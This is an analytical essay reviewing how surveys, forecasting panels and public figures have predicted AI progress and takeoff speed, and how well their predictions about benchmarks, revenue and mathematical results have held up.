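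AI Impacts has asked researchers about an intelligence explosion in three surveys. Respondents read an argument that, if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. They said how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. Other questions covered the first 2 and 30 years after HLMI. About 300 people answered each question in 2023. The table gives the medians from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

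| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Technological progress is dramatically faster 2 years after HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The first three rows are fairly consistent. If the chance of much faster progress is 20 per cent after 2 years and 80 per cent after 30, it should be around 40 per cent after 5, close to the range that researchers gave for the argument. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* summed up the 2016 answers by calling explosive progress "possible but improbable", which fits the 2-year estimate but not the 30-year one.

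The surveys did not include a question about median takeoff length, but the last two rows give a rough estimate. The chance rises from 10 per cent after 2 years to 60 per cent after 30, so it passes 50 per cent after about 17 to 24 years, depending on the shape of the curve. Most of that time comes after casens's clock would have stopped, since HLMI already does every task better than human workers. The researchers and the Metaculus forecasters disagree mainly about when AI will reach that level. Adding the Metaculus medians gives 2030, while the researchers' combined forecast is 2047.

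Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions once HLMI existed. Its definition of HLMI was easier to meet than the one AI Impacts uses. The median estimates were a 10 per cent chance within 2 years and a 75 per cent chance within 30.

| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
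|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on AGI | 15% | 90% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% |
| Members of a Greek AI association | 5% | 55% |
| The most-cited AI researchers | 5% | 50% |

Attendees of an AGI conference expected the fastest takeoff and the most-cited researchers expected the slowest, so survey forecasts of takeoff depend heavily on who is asked.

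Researchers' median probability of a very fast takeoff has stayed close to 10 per cent for a decade, even though their forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 alone. Perhaps they think the speed of takeoff is unrelated to its date. They may also write "10 per cent" for anything they consider unlikely when they have not worked out a figure.

The latest of these answers date from October 2023. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). A researcher could favour this while expecting takeoff to last for decades, so the result is not a forecast of takeoff speed.

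### Panels on AI that speeds up AI research

Two panels have forecast early signs of a takeoff rather than its length. For its 2025 pilot study, METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. This was defined as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median forecast was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

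The two groups nearly agreed once METR asked them to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that assumption, the experts put the chance of a tripling at 20.5 per cent and the superforecasters at 18 per cent. Assuming success on day-long research tasks made little difference, because many participants already expected AI to manage those by 2027.

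The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what would happen outside AI companies. For events such as world energy use doubling within a year or a disaster on the scale of COVID, the experts' medians were all above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5 per cent. Asking them to assume that AI progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold, did not close the gap. The experts mostly took such a speedup to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects. With 18 participants, the numbers are only suggestive, but they show that people can agree about a software intelligence explosion and still disagree widely about what the following decades would look like.

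LEAP's fourth survey wave, in November and December 2025, covered AI research and development. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent by solving five of the test's 15 problems. A commenter pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than the score suggests.

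The panel also forecast steady growth in other measures. The median expert expected leading AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030, or about 7 per cent a year. Anyone who expected one of those companies to build superintelligence by then would presumably expect a much higher value. The median expert also expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, or about 17 per cent a year. That would be slow if AI were already building its own chip factories, but it is compatible with a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new computers.

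One answer suggests faster change. The median expert gave a 50% chance that, by the end of 2032, at least three companies with five or fewer full-time staff would each be worth $10 billion or more. AI would probably have to do most of the work at such a company. Yet about five months later, LEAP's experts gave 2050 as their median year for AGI, even assuming it arrives this century. They may think a tiny company can become that valuable with AI far short of AGI, or that investors will value these companies highly long before their AI can do what is promised.

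## How well earlier forecasts have done

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2030 or 2050, but the people who make such forecasts have also predicted test scores, company revenue and mathematical discoveries, and many of those predictions can now be checked. Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. Their predictions about jobs and economic growth were more accurate. Several company leaders gave dates that were too early.

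### A survey of forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people, most of whom had heard about the survey on X or through AI Digest's newsletter. About three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, mostly for five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys.

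| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
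| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall. Two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 24 per cent before some people answered.

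The worst benchmark error was on Cybench. Judging from the few dozen people who explained their answers, Epoch AI thinks some did not extend the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores because those scores would suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks.

Revenue was almost double the forecast, partly because the survey's starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, was out of date. Many forecasters also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew 4.8-fold. The companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024, so even tripling would have brought revenue to only $19.2 billion.

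The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for the ability to act independently and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and similar weapons, because forecasters doubted that models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time.

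People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year of benchmark results therefore did little to show which group was right about HLMI.

### Todd's comparison over 18 months

The forecasts that Todd compared in October were less accurate (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic.

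Some of his examples come from LEAP, which he joined in August 2025. His own forecasts for the two benchmarks in the table were higher than most.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
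| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | LEAP's medians: 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes, measured on 8 May 2026 |

At the start of 2025, AI Digest's respondents correctly expected AI to score about 40 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of that year. In August, with more information, Todd expected only 32 per cent by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. The earlier group probably did better because its members already expected fast progress.

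Before the Forecasting Research Institute closed its survey, AI had almost reached the time horizon that LEAP's panel expected for the end of the year. Todd says AI reached a three-hour time horizon in April, so the model that did so probably existed before many panelists answered. Part of their error was misjudging what AI could already do. Superforecasters were no more cautious than the experts on this question.

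Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how quickly a low test score can become a high one. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to rise from 2 to 4 per cent as from 10 to 20.

The results were still within the range he had given for three of his five formal forecasts, and in the other two he expected slower progress than occurred. His forecast that the leading companies would have annual revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

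Most forecasters, including Todd, had also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. The forecasters in AI Digest's survey overestimated public concern. Some had expected job losses and safety worries to make technology a leading political issue within the year.

### Mathematics

The largest errors are in forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd reports that the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve an open problem of this kind until about 2054. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040.

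In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he found the proof with Claude. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes.

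Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast for AI and a problem of this kind |
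|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Median year about 2054 |
| LEAP's median expert | 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | – | 7% by December 2027 |
| Top human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% by the end of 2026 |

The last row comes from *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, calls AI "a forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well on other subjects seem to fail on it. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but both groups underestimated AI.

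A researcher whose median was 2054 could still have thought 2026 was possible. If they thought the chance was the same every year, a median 30 years away implies a chance of about 5 per cent within the first two years. Events that well-calibrated people call 5 or 10 per cent likely do sometimes happen, so one such event is little evidence of a bad forecast. It is more worrying that nearly every group was surprised in the same direction.

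The forecasters in the last row had come much closer than the researchers. A 5 per cent chance in the second half of 2026, repeated in every later half-year, would give a median around the start of 2033. They had probably moved their dates a long way since 2024, but not far enough.

A few people had expected something like this. Gary Marcus dismissed a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as "pure fantasy", but Todd counts it as one of the few correct ones. In May 2026 a contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) bet that AI mathematics would not soon reach a plateau. Others were too early. *2025 in AI predictions* records Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025.

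Ordinary expert opinion was far more cautious. As late as August 2025, *The Mathematician's Assistant* called AI resolving major conjectures "a distant prospect". Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. That belief was reasonable, and it also underlies many forecasts that AGI will arrive late.

AI's share of the credit varies by result. According to coverage collected in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge's Riemann proof took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance, while most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October each came from a single prompt. LEAP's question counts substantial assistance from AI, so the Riemann proof easily qualifies. Someone who reads the researchers' question as asking about AI working alone could reasonably doubt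 that the proof counts, but would have less reason to doubt the October results.

Famous successes also give a one-sided picture of what AI can do. FrontierMath has a separate collection of 49 unsolved problems, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that AI had solved ten of them by autumn 2026, five alone and five with people. The ten included 6 of the 22 problems rated "moderately interesting" and 1 of the 3 rated a "breakthrough". The collection is a fairer test than a list of AI's best results because people posed the problems before anyone knew which ones AI would solve. Progress was still much faster than almost anyone had forecast, though 39 problems remained unsolved.

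### The 2022 tournament and older surveys

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released, so those forecasts can be tested over a longer period. The tournament had four stages over four months. According to Hadshar, the organisers rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accuracy.

On AI questions, the superforecasters had on average given a probability of 9.7 per cent to what later happened, and the experts 24.6 per cent, according to You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent*. The paper describes these figures as estimates made in hindsight, which does not fit a tournament held in 2022, so they may be unreliable. If they are right, both groups did badly. A single forecast of 9.7 per cent for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.82, and one of 24.6 per cent has a score of 0.57.

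Good records elsewhere may have encouraged the error. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, points out that predicting no change works well until something changes. He imagines a world with a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year. In a typical run of 50 years with one catastrophe, always forecasting 2 per cent gives a total Brier score of 0.98, compared with 1.00 for always forecasting zero (lower is better). The better forecaster finishes only slightly ahead, after being behind every year until the catastrophe. A tournament that selects people after a few quiet years could easily pick the worse forecasters.

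Superforecasters also disagree with one another. Sempere's group, Samotsvety, expected more from AI than the superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute chose for the tournament, so the tournament's result depends partly on who took part.

An analysis for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had also underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise.

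The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 did better at first. After ChatGPT came out, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their predicted dates for 32 specific milestones. By then, AI had begun to write high school essays but could not yet fold laundry or master Angry Birds. Overall, the article judged the researchers "just right". However, their answer about mathematics in 2024 would have misled anyone who relied on it.

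### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made many checkable predictions, and its authors have graded them twice. For each numerical prediction, they compare AI's actual progress with the progress the scenario predicted by that date. A pace of 50 per cent means AI has made half the predicted progress.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65 per cent, though the figure depended on how they averaged. When they averaged within categories first, they got 58 to 66 per cent. When they weighted every prediction equally, they got a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, but they thought equal weighting was a worse guide.

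The individual results varied widely:

- The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5, less than a fifth of the predicted rise.
- OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the leading company reached that value in the scenario.
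- Time horizons were growing at 104 per cent of the pace in a central run of the authors' 2025 model, but at only 66 per cent of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

The authors also gave themselves a lower score for their forecast of how much AI would speed up research, mostly because they later decided that the speedup in early 2025 was smaller than they had believed at the time. Their written descriptions were more accurate. They had expected AI agents in 2025 to be impressive but unreliable, with personal assistants struggling to find users while coding agents began to change programmers' work.

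By August, the authors estimated the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Part of the increase may come from a change in what they graded. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* left out some predictions about computing power and the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which would have included the poor SWE-bench result. It was reasonable to drop the mid-2025 predictions, since they are weak evidence about the pace in mid-2026, but the new estimate is not directly comparable with the earlier one.

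The August grading also found clear misses. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and prioritizes computing power, but the authors saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was on public concern about AI, which had not risen in the survey they used, though they wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey. But they were about right that Chinese models would be six months behind the best American ones.

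Even *AI 2027* underestimated AI company revenue. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. He considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Overall progress was slower than it predicted, at 75 per cent of the forecast pace, but most other forecasts were further off because they predicted progress that was too slow.

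### Company leaders' predictions

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger, a website that tracks well-known predictions about AI, had graded five of the 11 on its list. It marked four of them as missed, including three made by company leaders.

| Speaker | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
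| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Marked as missed |

Musk made a similar prediction in May 2024. When asked how long it would be until AGI, he answered "Next year", according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). That deadline has passed, and the first of his newer ones, the end of 2026, is close.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months. That did not happen across the software industry. By 2026, though, as Amodei has since pointed out, models were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. He was wrong about the timing and extent of the change, but he identified a real change when many people thought his claim absurd.

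When a leader says something will happen in six months, Todd suggests expecting it in six to 18. This correction fits Amodei's prediction fairly well if one counts only AI companies, but it does not yet work for Musk. Nobody knows whether it would work for a forecast of three or ten years.

Whether Altman's prediction was right depends on what "join the workforce" means for an agent. Lifland and Kokotajlo quote Anthropic's announcement that its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year in September 2025. Customers were clearly using it for work, but someone who expected agents to take over whole jobs would still call the prediction wrong.

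The fourth miss is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, so people should stop training them. AI Forecast Ledger graded it by employment, and the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That increase shows that the career advice was bad, but not whether AI could read scans better than radiologists by 2021.

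The one forecast that came true was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet against Paul Christiano that AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did so in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42. This does not show that Yudkowsky expected it, because a bet at good odds can be worth taking even when the event is unlikely.

One success in five is less bad than it sounds, partly because the website chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. Forecasts with early dates are also the first to be proved wrong. Anyone who predicted AGI for 2025 has already been proved wrong, while Yann LeCun's forecast that human-level AI was about a decade away is still open. If AI reached human level in 2028, the list would include some large errors by sceptics.

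Sceptics have been right about some short-term questions too. Marcus said in 2025 that no single AI system would manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage by the end of that year, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks him correct. It marks the programmer Victor Taelin wrong for forecasting that AGI, which he defined as an algorithm as good as himself at proving theorems in a proof assistant, would exist by then.

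### From benchmark errors to AGI dates

Even if forecasters keep underestimating AI, it is hard to say how much earlier their AGI dates should be, because the correction depends on which past forecast is used. In August 2025 Todd expected FrontierMath to be nearly solved in 2030, up to 64 months later, but it took about 13. Shortening the wait for AGI by the same factor of five would move LEAP's median from 2050 to early 2031. AI Digest's respondents, however, were right about the same benchmark for 2025, so a correction based on their forecast would leave the median at 2050.

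The errors are also much less independent than they look. FrontierMath scores, revenue and time horizons appear in more than one of these comparisons, and all three rose partly because AI improved faster from 2024 on. A forecaster who missed that change would have been wrong about all three, so adding ten more benchmarks would lengthen the list of errors without adding much new evidence. According to Alexander, some experts deny that AI is especially hard to forecast.

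Benchmarks also leave out much of what people mean by AGI. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research in a company with millions of lines of code. Eli Lifland's and Ege Erdil's AGI forecasts differ by decades. An important reason is that Erdil thinks benchmark scores are weaker evidence of how close AGI is, so he could accept every result in Todd's comparison without changing his forecast.

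The mathematical results are harder to dismiss this way. Open problems have no known answer, and many people had expected solving them to require a kind of insight that AI lacked. Those people now have less reason to believe that a lack of insight puts AGI decades away. But proofs are easier to check than most work, so people who doubt AI's management, physical skill or judgement have less reason to change their minds.

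AI revenue reflects usefulness better than an artificial test does, because customers pay for what they find useful. It grew faster than even the respondents to AI Digest's survey expected, which counts against the idea that AI is improving only on tests. But revenue can also grow because companies sell existing abilities to more people.

Someone who expects AGI in 2050 and someone who expects a fast takeoff in 2028 would both have predicted an ordinary economy in 2026, since a fast takeoff comes with little economic warning. The correct forecasts about jobs and growth therefore don't prove that later dates are right.
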